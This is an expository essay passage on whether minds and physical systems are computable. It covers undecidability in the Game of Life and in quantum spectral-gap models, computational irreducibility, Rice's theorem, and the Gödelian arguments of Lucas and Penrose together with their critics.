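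The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin made a similar claim about a recipe with the instruction "toss lightly until the mixture is crumbly". They said no computer could work out how long to toss, because that depends on things like humidity that nobody can specify beforehand. Cooper (2013), in *The Mathematician's Bias*, replies that a program might be able to do it if we modelled the whole situation, including the cook, the kitchen and the ingredients.

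Cooper, a mathematician, hoped to find uncomputability in nature. He proposed that emergent patterns are those definable in terms of simpler processes, and mathematical definitions can pick out uncomputable things. But in *The Machine as Data*, Cooper (2015) also admits that the halting problem is uncomputable only because programs may run for an unlimited time, and that this source of uncomputability disappears in the everyday world.

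### Computable but impossible to state in advance

A recent mathematical model separates the two ideas that the argument from affordances combines. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) asks whether we can say in advance which features of a system we will need in order to predict it.

The model has a display and an endless row of hidden switches, each of which stays on or off forever. At each step, a controller either copies one switch to the display or leaves the display off. To predict the display, we need to know only the switches the controller will copy. If it will copy switches 2, 5 and 2 again, only switches 2 and 5 matter.

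In one version, the controller chooses switches 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we know that every switch will matter eventually. In the other version, the controller runs every computer program a little at a time and chooses switch *n* when it finds that program *n* has halted. Switch *n* will ever matter if and only if program *n* halts, so no program can determine, for every switch, whether it will ever matter.

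Yet an ordinary program can compute every step of this system. A system can be computable even though no method can identify everything that will become relevant to it, so "not computable" does not follow from "nobody can say in advance".

Palessandro also considers whether we can list all possible descriptions of a system. Each description groups together the states it treats as the same. A system with only ten states has 115,975 such groupings, and for a system with infinitely many states no program can list them all. This limit, too, is compatible with computable laws. In a finite system both problems disappear in principle, although the calculations might be too long to carry out.

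Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current AI systems are somewhat unpredictable, but evolution and human art are "unprestatable", because nobody can predict how the space of possibilities itself will change. They might object that Palessandro's switches were all present from the start, but so are the particles in a physical simulation of an artist, and describing those particles in new ways doesn't require new laws for how they move.

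### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues apply similar reasoning to relevance. An organism's surroundings have countless features, and it must pick out the few that matter before it can solve any problem. They call this relevance realisation. A program could search for the relevant features, but it would first need to know where to search, which is another problem of relevance. They conclude that organisms must do something that isn't entirely algorithmic to avoid an endless regress.

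The regress resembles Dreyfus's argument about rules for applying rules, and it can stop in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues' own example is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison. They explain that it doesn't intend anything or know how it chooses. Generations of trial and error have left it with chemical machinery that responds to some substances and not others. The bacterium doesn't first decide which substances are relevant, and a program that computed its chemistry wouldn't have to either.

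Human judgements of relevance are far more flexible, but Jaeger and colleagues apply the same regress argument to all organisms. If chemistry can stop the regress in a bacterium, they need a further reason to think that the physics of a brain can't stop it in a person. AI researchers have also used the theory. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns it into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. This shows that the theory can be useful without Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion, but it doesn't refute them, because they allow that programs can imitate relevance realisation.

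They distinguish simulating a process from claiming that the process is a computation, and they say that the real issue about organisms is formalisability rather than computability. Understood this way, their argument is about whether exact rules exist in terms of goals and relevance, and whether computation explains cognition, so it does not rule out a physical simulation of the brain.

Some recent work in the same tradition also makes claims that could be true even if a program could predict everything a person does. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that genuine understanding requires a stake in one's own existence, which living things have through their metabolism and which better sensors and motors can't give a machine. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger discusses his argument that people couldn't seamlessly replace themselves with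 machine parts over time.

But Jaeger and colleagues also say that, if Rosen is right, organisms are a counterexample to the physical Church-Turing thesis. That is a claim about what programs can compute, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that their account of how organisms pursue goals is "completely compatible with the known laws of physics". If the known laws are computable and govern every molecule in an organism, the simulation argument applies to that organism. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to identify an uncomputable process in known physics or show that molecules in a living body don't move as those laws predict.

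## Undecidable questions about systems with computable parts

Even if computable laws govern every molecule in a living body, there might be facts about the body as a whole that no program can find. Mathematicians have proved that such facts exist for some much simpler systems.

### The Game of Life

The British mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. Each cell of an infinite square grid is either alive or dead, and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At each step, all the cells update at the same time. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

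Three live cells in a diagonal line on an otherwise empty grid die out in two steps. In the first step, each end cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two and survives. No dead cell touches all three, so no new cell comes alive. The remaining cell then has no live neighbours, so it dies in the second step.

Three live cells in a horizontal row, by contrast, form a pattern that alternates forever between a row and a column. In the first step, the end cells die and the middle one survives, as before, but the dead cells directly above and below the middle one come alive because each touches all three live cells. The second step turns the resulting column back into the original row.

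Other small patterns are much harder to follow. One with only five live cells, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle down.

Patterns can also compute. A glider is a small pattern that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) explains that repeating patterns can store information, gliders can carry it across the grid, and collisions between gliders can process it. With enough of these parts, a pattern can run any program. *Playing Games with Algorithms* credits Rendell with building an explicit Turing machine in Life.

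Suppose a program could tell, for every pattern, whether it will ever die out. Given any program P, we could lay out a pattern that runs P and erases itself completely if P halts. The pattern would die out exactly when P halts, so we could solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so whether a pattern will ever die out is undecidable. *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) notes that the proof depends on patterns that erase themselves completely when the program they run halts.

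Each step is still easy to compute. A pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so if it starts inside a 10 × 10 square, a program can compute its state after 1,000 steps by tracking a square 2,010 cells wide. If the pattern ever dies out, we will eventually find out by running the program. But if it lives forever, there may be no step at which we can be sure that it will.

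This difficulty does not arise on a finite grid. If everything outside a 10 × 10 square stays dead, there are only 2<sup>100</sup> possible arrangements, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A pattern that is still alive after that many steps must have repeated an arrangement, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. As *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out, a program can therefore settle the question for any finite version of the game by running the game long enough.

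Undecidability can also arise from looking back a single step. In *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, Salo and Törmä (2023) prove that no program can tell, for every pattern that repeats across the infinite grid, whether any arrangement leads to it in one step. Although only one step is involved, the repeating block can be any size, so there is no limit to the number of cases.

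People can still answer particular questions about Life's infinite grid. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) found two finite patterns that can each appear at arbitrarily late times. They proved, partly by computer, that no grid possible at arbitrarily late times contains both.

### Magnets and energy gaps

Physicists have found similar limits in models of matter. An Ising lattice is a simple model of a magnet in which each point of a grid has a spin of 0 or 1 and the energy depends on how neighbouring spins are set. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) studied infinite lattices made of identical blocks.

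They designed the blocks to act as logic circuits when the energy is at its lowest. If the spins along one edge represent an input, the spins along the opposite edge must then represent the correct output. A magnetic field sets the first row of the lattice to the starting state of a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change by a fixed rule, as in Life. The blocks make each later row represent the next step, so the magnet's lowest-energy state contains the automaton's whole endless history.

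Gu and colleagues then added "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0 depending on whether a certain cell is alive. This makes the magnetisation (the proportion of spins in state 1) depend mainly on the proportion of living cells over the automaton's whole history. No program can determine the proportion of living cells for every automaton, so none can determine the magnetisation of every such magnet from its interactions.

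Gu and colleagues conclude that even a "theory of everything" for particles might not allow us to derive every law of large-scale behaviour. But their theorem applies only to an infinite lattice in exactly its lowest-energy state. For a magnet with 100 spins, a program could find that state by comparing the energies of all 2<sup>100</sup> arrangements.

They anticipate this objection. They accept that most scientists think finite systems are computable, but reply that physicists understand real materials by using concepts that apply only to infinite ones. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) gives the example of a phase transition, such as the sudden change when a material becomes magnetic. Strictly speaking, no finite system has one, so a careful observer of a real magnet would find a very steep rise instead of a jump.

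This example also shows why the reply is limited. The infinite model is useful because a large real magnet behaves almost exactly like it, but we may learn very little about any finite magnet from a model whose magnetisation depends on the outcome of an endless computation.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, show that a property that is computable for every finite system can be undecidable in the infinite limit. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest energy and its next lowest. For every whole number *n*, they describe a square grid of quantum particles with the same interactions throughout. If a certain universal Turing machine halts on input *n*, the gap is at least 1 on every large enough grid. If the machine never halts, the gap shrinks to zero as the grid grows, and in the limit the possible energies above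 the lowest one form a continuous range.

The lowest-energy state of each grid contains a record of the machine's computation. The particles also form a tiling pattern that never repeats, with squares of increasing size. Each square holds a copy of the machine, and larger squares give their copies more tape and time. Every copy that halts adds a little energy, and on a large enough grid these additions open a gap.

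A physicist who studied larger and larger grids might therefore see no sign of a gap until one suddenly appeared at some threshold size. No program can compute this threshold for every *n*, although a program can calculate the gap of any one finite grid as accurately as we like.

Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as highly artificial. Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and the researchers didn't know whether the result would still hold if the interactions changed slightly. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result from grids to chains of particles, and *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behaviour of such chains is unstable.

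Cubitt and colleagues note that this kind of undecidability "always concerns infinite families of systems". They also prove that, for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there are individual infinite grids for which the axioms don't settle whether there is a gap. This second result is a limit on what we can prove. If a single grid has a yes-or-no answer, one of two short programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer, even if we can't prove which.

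Neither theorem is directly about anything like a brain, which is finite and much too warm to be in its lowest-energy state. Predicting a person's behavior, such as what she will order in a restaurant, doesn't require knowing what would happen if her brain grew without limit.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility applies to finite times as well. In *A New Kind of Science*, he calls a system irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position at any time. Wolfram strongly suspects that brains are irreducible, even though their components follow definite laws, and thinks this is why human behaviour seems free of such laws.

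When a system is irreducible, there is no shortcut to predicting its behaviour, so we have to run it step by step. Some questions about it may also be undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of work is guaranteed to answer them. Wolfram illustrates the connection with four patterns in a cellular automaton. One dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017, but the fate of the other two is still unclear after a million. We can find out what happens at step 1,017 by running 1,017 steps, but no number of steps is sure to tell us what happens in the end. Wolfram's note *Undecidability in cellular automata* reports that almost all questions about the ultimate behaviour of one-dimensional automata are undecidable, while questions about a finite number of steps tend to be decidable.

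Wolfram's definition is hard to apply because "almost as many steps" is vague. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) propose a formal version and prove that if a system's behaviour meets their definition, its *n*th state can't be computed faster than by simulating the system. The definition applies to computable functions, so an irreducible system is computable. If Wolfram is right about brains, simulating the woman's brain can still reveal what she will order, but no method can do so much faster than following her brain step by step, as with Bedau's weak emergence.

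### Simple rules on a larger scale

Even a system that is irreducible in detail may have features that are easy to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such features in the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

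One of them, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can group the cells in threes and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Under rule 146, three adjacent cells can all become black only if those cells and one more on each side were all black one step earlier. So for a block to be black, all nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks must have been black three steps earlier.

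So the blocks follow their own exact rule, known as rule 128. A block will be black three steps from now if it and both neighbouring blocks are black now, and white otherwise. Black regions can therefore only shrink. Someone interested only in solid black blocks can use this simple rule and ignore the rest of the pattern.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact larger-scale rules for 240 of the 256 automata. They don't know whether the other 16 have no such rules or whether the search needed more computing power.

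Some larger-scale descriptions of cellular automata are trivial. Rule 110, for example, can run any program, so many questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. Yet its simplest larger-scale description records only whether a certain sequence of five cells is present. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so it can be present only at the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld give better examples in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. One is an automaton with 14 possible states per cell that can imitate every other cellular automaton. When they grouped its cells in pairs, they found a four-state description that never changes and tracks three kinds of lasting structure. Another is a model of traffic on a single-lane road, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. If we describe each pair of spaces only as empty,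 half full or full, these descriptions follow exact rules, and the full pairs show where the traffic jams are.

These results show that a system with undecidable long-term behaviour can have simple large-scale laws. They are less helpful for understanding beliefs and wants, because Israeli and Goldenfeld could try many ways of grouping cells and keep the ones that worked. Beliefs and wants are categories we already have, and they may not be among the groupings that follow exact rules.

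### Translating physical states into mental descriptions

The same approach can make the question about minds more precise. Let *x* be the physical state of the woman and the restaurant at one moment, and let *f* be the rule that gives their state one short time step later. After *t* steps, the state is *f*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*), or *f* applied *t* times to *x*. If *f* is computable, a program can find this state by applying *f* repeatedly, using random numbers if chance plays a part. The state includes the woman's movements and the sounds she makes, so the program can find those too.

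Let *M* be the function that maps each physical state to a mental description, such as "she wants the fish". The mental description after *t* steps is *M*(*f*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*)). If the mental supervenes on the physical, each complete physical state has only one correct mental description, but there may still be no program that computes *M*.

The physical state may have to include much more than the woman's brain. Cooper discusses Searle's example of someone who puts three beers on a pub table and says whose is whose. Sally can now complain if Marianne drinks her beer, although nothing about the glass has changed. Cooper thinks this suggests a higher level of information that algorithms alone don't capture, but he also mentions the reply that a computer server can grant similar rights by issuing electronic tickets. To translate the scene correctly, *M* needs a record of what people said,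 either in *x* itself or in the drinkers' memories.

The Game of Life provides an example of an uncomputable *M*. Let *f* be Conway's rule, and let *M* describe a pattern as mortal if it ever dies out and immortal if it doesn't. Every pattern is one or the other, but no program can determine which for every pattern. A program can still compute the pattern at any given step, because applying Conway's rule doesn't require knowing whether the pattern is mortal.

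Mortality follows its own exact law, since a mortal pattern stays mortal and an immortal one stays immortal. So a level can have exact rules even if no program can determine which description applies. The two-digit counter discussed earlier is the opposite case, because anyone can read its first digit but no exact rule describes how that digit changes.

A level has exact rules of this kind if there is a function *g* for which *M*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*M*(*x*)) for every state *x*. Letting the system run and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying the higher-level rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld used essentially this test for their larger-scale rules. Whether the mental level passes this test is a separate question from whether *M* is computable.

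### One brain has a finite translation table

For a single brain, *M* is almost certainly computable for the trivial reason that it can be written as a finite table with one mental description for each brain state, and every finite table is computable. A brain has a limited size, and noise hides differences below a certain level, so we can reasonably treat it as having finitely many distinguishable states. If we described 86 billion neurons only by their voltages, with 1,000 distinguishable levels for each, there would be 10<sup>258,000,000,000</sup> states. Chemistry, connections and the surroundings would add vastly more, but the number would still be finite.

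This is the finite-table argument again, applied to descriptions instead of behaviour, and it still gives no way to find the correct table.

Some questions about mental states may have no definite answer. If the woman half wants the steak, there may be no fact about whether she wants the fish. The table's entry could then be "unclear". But if the boundary of "unclear" were also vague, *M* wouldn't be a well-defined function, which is a different problem from being uncomputable.

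*M* can therefore be uncomputable only if it has to cover an unlimited family of systems, or if its descriptions depend on an unlimited future or on infinitely fine physical differences. Given the theorems about noise, anything a person reliably does is unlikely to depend on infinitely fine differences. Ordinary mental descriptions don't seem to depend on an unlimited future either. For example, "She will never forgive him" is a claim only about the rest of her life.

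### Rice's theorem

Undecidability is a more serious possibility for an unlimited family of systems. We might want a single method that could find the thoughts, if any, of every possible physical system, including people, animals and machines of any size. A similar problem in computer science is to work out from a program's code what function the program computes.

In 1951 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can tell in every case, from a program's code, whether the function it computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all such functions have or none do.

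For example, suppose we had a program that could always tell whether other programs square the number they receive. To find out whether some program P halts on an input *i*, we could write a new program T that takes a number *n*, runs P on *i*, and returns *n*² if P finishes. If P runs forever, T never returns anything, so T squares its input only if P halts. We could therefore solve the halting problem by checking whether T squares its input.

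Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to matter and call the result "Rice's theorem for physical systems". If a physical system can contain any computer, and some observable property of the system depends on that computer's output, no program can determine that property for every such system.

Something similar would be true of minds if what a system thinks depended on how it would respond to every possible input, with no limit on the size of the system or the length of the input. A method that could always identify such thoughts from physical structure might then solve the halting problem. Whether mental states are like this is disputed. Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, so it doesn't rule out checking how the program runs. For instance, a program can easily check whether another program halts within a thousand steps. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to what the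 woman wants if that depends on how her brain is working at the moment, or on what she would do in the next hour.

The theorem also doesn't prevent us from understanding individual programs. Any programmer can see that "multiply the input by itself and return the result" computes squares. Programmers also write code in restricted forms that make it easier to check. Human brains are a restricted family too, with similar parts and a shared history, so a method that reads them well doesn't have to work for every possible thinker.

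### What people can tell about one another

If no general method could decide *M*, a psychologist who knew all of physics might still need separate evidence to decide what an unfamiliar creature was thinking. There might be no procedure for deriving a psychology of all possible minds from physics. This would support the view that psychology needs its own concepts and methods. The lack of a general method wouldn't make a person's behaviour uncomputable or let her beliefs move molecules in ways that physics doesn't predict.

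There is also a limit on how much of ordinary mental life an uncomputable *M* could cover. Suppose a friend can reliably find out what the woman wants by watching her and asking questions for an hour. If the physics of both people is computable, a program can simulate them and their conversation, then output the friend's conclusion. The same method would work for any system the friend could reliably interpret. So if computable physics governs human observers, none of them could reliably give the right mental description in every case an uncomputable *M* covers.

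## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematical insight is uncomputable

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that human observers are computable, and they argue from a high-level ability, mathematical insight, rather than from physics. They argue that mathematicians can see that certain statements are true although no program could establish them, so no program can reproduce everything the mind does. Penrose adds that if this insight comes from the brain, the brain's physics must be uncomputable too, which would make at least one premise of the simulation argument false.

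### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a program can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, follows from its axioms.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. In its modern form, for every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

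Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For any such system F, he could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G(F). If F did contain a proof of G(F), one could also prove in F that this proof exists. That would amount to proving that G(F) is false, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

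F can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. So if F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out for a consistent F. Gödel's second theorem therefore states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Consistency is closely related to the halting problem. A program can go through all possible proofs in F and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. F is consistent exactly when this program never halts.

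### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Any machine proposed as a model of the mind works by finitely many definite rules, so the truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine can't produce G(F) as a truth.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
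4. So the person can do something that the machine can't.
5. This applies to every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas argued that adding G(F) to the machine's axioms makes it correspond to a different system, which has its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever follows some finite rule, and a person who knows the rule can find a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

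Hofstadter objected in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that people would eventually fail at this too. The later stages get more and more complicated, and no algorithm fixed in advance covers them all, as Feferman (1995) also notes in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*. Lucas took the lack of an algorithm as a point in the mind's favour, but he gave no evidence that a person could handle every stage.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

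The disputed step is the third. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960.

Lucas admitted that there is "no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency. He argued that people are fundamentally consistent because they treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. But even if someone knows that she is consistent, she can't conclude that F is consistent unless she also knows that F describes her.

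*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Its example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. If it were false, the program would halt, and Peano arithmetic could prove that it does, which would contradict the new axiom. The enlarged system is therefore consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was.

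Settling this one case wouldn't be enough for Lucas, whose argument requires that people can judge the consistency of any system a defender of machines might propose. Koellner points out that someone who could do this could also identify every program that runs forever. No program can do that, so assuming that people can means assuming what Lucas set out to prove.

Lucas claimed only that for each machine there is at least one truth that it cannot produce but a person can see. He accepted that machines might be far better than people at producing truths of arithmetic.

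In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Gödel's theorem, that perhaps a person is a Turing machine but can't find out which one. Even if someone showed her the program that describes her mathematical abilities, she might have no way of telling that it never produces a contradiction.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had already discussed the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines in 1950. He agreed that for any given machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all. But he replied that nobody had proved the human intellect is free from such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. Answering a question that one machine can't shows superiority only over that machine, since another machine might be able to answer it.

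Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat all machines at once. He argued that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine, and one failure is enough to show that it isn't the same as the mind. This is a fair answer to Turing's last point, but not to the point about mistakes. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it sets no such limit on a machine that sometimes contradicts itself. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent.

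Hofstadter explained how a machine that follows exact rules can make mistakes. A laptop's circuits can work perfectly while its screen displays "2 + 2 = 5". Similarly, a simulation of a mathematician's brain would apply exact formal rules to ions and voltages at the bottom level, but the reasoning at the top level would be informal and fallible. The simulated mathematician might guess, reason by analogy or believe a faulty proof.

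Lucas ignores this difference in his first step. The simulation's rules specify how ions move, not how to prove theorems, and they can be entirely reliable even if the mathematician isn't. We could still list every arithmetical statement she would ever assert and treat the list as a formal system. But if the list contains contradictions, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes. In a reply to critics, he explains that his argument is about what people could in principle come to see through mathematical understanding, not what they happen to write down (Penrose, 1996).

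### Gödel's either-or conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle, or both.

To see why, suppose a machine can prove exactly what an idealised human mathematician can prove, and that all of it is true. The machine's system F is then consistent, so G(F) is true but F can't prove it. The mathematician can't prove G(F) either, because she can prove only what F can, and she can't disprove it, because it is true and she proves only truths. So the second alternative holds if some machine matches her, and the first holds if none does.

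Gödel called this either-or conclusion a "mathematically established fact". He believed the mind surpasses every machine, but didn't think he had proved it. If the mind were a machine, he said, it couldn't completely understand its own functioning.

Koellner makes this precise with a formal theory of what the idealised mathematician can prove. The theory includes generous assumptions about her. She knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every logical conclusion from what she knows, proves only truths, and can prove of anything she has proved that it is provable. Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem of this theory. Results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson then show which claims about machines are compatible with it:

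| Claim | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine can prove exactly what she can prove | Yes |
| She can prove that some machine does this | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that she can prove does this | No |

Nobody can derive Lucas's conclusion from these assumptions. A person may be able to know that she is a machine, but she can't know which machine she is. These two claims are easy to confuse, and Koellner suspects Lucas and Penrose may have done so.

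The mathematician in these results is very unlike a real person, since most truths of logic are too long for anyone to read. But Lucas and Penrose need some idealisation, because a program can reproduce everything a real person writes in a lifetime, by the finite-table argument. Even a proof that the idealised mathematician is uncomputable would therefore leave open whether anything in a real brain is uncomputable.

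### Penrose's first argument

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his original paper, Lucas (2003) acknowledges that Turing's theorem about machines is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines more directly. Penrose used a version of Turing's theorem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). We can number all the programs that take one whole number as input, and write C<sub>q</sub>(n) for program q running on input n.

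1. Suppose that a program A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program never halts. If A halts on the pair (q, n), then C<sub>q</sub>(n) runs forever.
2. A running on the pair (n, n) depends on only one number, so it is one of the numbered programs, say number k. A(n, n) is then the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(n).
3. When n is k, A(k, k) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(k).
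4. If this computation halted, then by step 1 it would run forever. So it never halts.
5. We have just established that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts, but A(k, k) never halts either, so A can't establish it.
6. So A doesn't capture every method after all.

Step 5 again requires knowledge of consistency, because we can establish that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts only if we know that A is never wrong. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true, where "sound" means that it gives only true results. Most critics could accept that, since mathematicians might use an algorithm that they can't know to be sound.

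The physicist Henry Stapp makes a related point in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*. If A describes what goes on in the brain, a mathematician who doesn't know A doesn't know the number k. She learns only the much weaker fact that there is some k for which C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. Stapp also doubts that a single program could combine all the ways of answering different questions. This second objection is weak, because a program that simulated a mathematician could take any question as its input.

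Penrose had tried to rule out an unknowable algorithm in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). That version goes roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians can convince one another, so if they judge truth by an algorithm, they must all use equivalent ones.
2. They don't accept results on the authority of obscure rules, because every step of a proof must reduce to something they can see to be true.
3. So they could see that their shared algorithm is sound.
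4. They could then see the truth of its Gödel sentence, which the algorithm itself can't establish.
5. So they don't judge truth by an algorithm.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain, containing nothing that looks like an axiom or a rule of proof. A mathematician could find each step of a written proof obvious without knowing whether the rules governing her neurons were reliable.

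Penrose also finds it hard to believe that natural selection produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, which was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand instead. But that ability could be computable, so the evolutionary argument doesn't help show that it isn't.

Feferman, a logician, also thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view. Mathematicians find proofs by combining rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through all possible deductions. That is a good reason to doubt that they think like theorem-proving machines, but a program simulating their brains wouldn't have to search that way either. Feferman also pointed out that we can sometimes become confident of a system's consistency by deriving it from a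 system we trust more, without direct insight into what the first system is about.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which does not require the mathematician to examine F and see that it is sound. In simplified form:

1. Suppose that F captures everything I can prove. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. I prove only truths, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to F as an axiom, the resulting system, F′, is sound too.
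3. So the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. In steps 1 to 3, I have proved that if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
5. F captures everything I can prove, so F can prove this conditional too.
6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can prove G(F′), which contradicts step 3.
7. So I am not F, whatever system F is.

Chalmers found this argument much more interesting than the first, but blamed the contradiction on the assumption that I know I prove only truths. That assumption leads to a contradiction even without assuming that I am a machine. Let S be the sentence "I can't prove S". If I could prove S, it would be false. But I know that I prove only truths, so I can't prove S. That is what S states, so I have now proved S.

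Dropping the supposition that I am F therefore doesn't remove the problem. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague had proved similar results in the 1960s. Shapiro also argues, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, that Penrose's premises seem inconsistent.

Penrose replied that we should apply "sound" only to claims that a given program never halts. A mathematician can then trust her own methods without paradox, because S isn't a claim of this kind. But the argument needs more than such claims, because the conditional in step 4 contains "I am F", a statement about everything the mathematician can prove. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, considers a similar proposal, to restrict the assumptions to statements of arithmetic, and finds that two steps of the argument would then no longer follow.

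Gödel had hoped that a solution to paradoxes of this kind would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018) tests this in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, using a theory of truth and provability that avoids the paradoxes. In that theory, Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable, but neither of its two alternatives can be proved or refuted on its own, and Penrose's argument is invalid. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps of Penrose's argument that Koellner rejects, provided we interpret the formulas as being about arithmetic, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

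### An argument without Gödel's theorem

In *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, Savelyev (2018) tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gödel's theorem. In the argument, a woman sits in an isolated room with a computer. An experimenter sends her a message that contains a program and asks her for a whole number. The program supposedly predicts her answer to that message. If she can run the program and get its prediction, she can add one and give the result as her answer, which makes the prediction wrong.

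But the program has to simulate her and her computer, which is itself running the program, so she may never get an answer. Savelyev's solution is for her to reason about the simulation. If the simulated woman obtained the prediction, she would add one to it, and the prediction would be wrong. So the simulated woman must get no answer. The real woman then runs only the part of the program that describes what she does when she gets no answer, and adds one to the result. If even this takes too long, she immediately gives any number, and the program is wrong about how long she takes.

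Savelyev concludes that a woman who behaves like this can't be both computable and sound. "Sound" here means that if the experimenter is right about her, the computation she chooses to run is equivalent to the experimenter's prediction. Assuming this is narrower than assuming she never makes a mathematical mistake, but she also has to assert that she is sound and rely on it in her reasoning.

The woman's contrariness isn't enough to make her uncomputable, because an ordinary program can be contrary in the same way. We can write one that takes any program as input, runs it and prints the result plus one. If the input program tries to predict this output, any prediction it makes will be wrong. Savelyev's argument therefore depends on the woman's trust in her own reasoning. Savelyev considers the objection that she might not be able to assert her own soundness and still be sound, and replies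 that we trust mathematics with our lives. But we can trust ordinary mathematics without trusting her judgement about a simulation of herself.

Savelyev (2022) claims less in a later paper, *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*. Savelyev suspects that any argument like Penrose's must contain an error, because each step of the supposedly uncomputable reasoning is itself a computable procedure. The paper extends Gödel's theorems to machines that can retract their assertions, and counts only the assertions they never retract.

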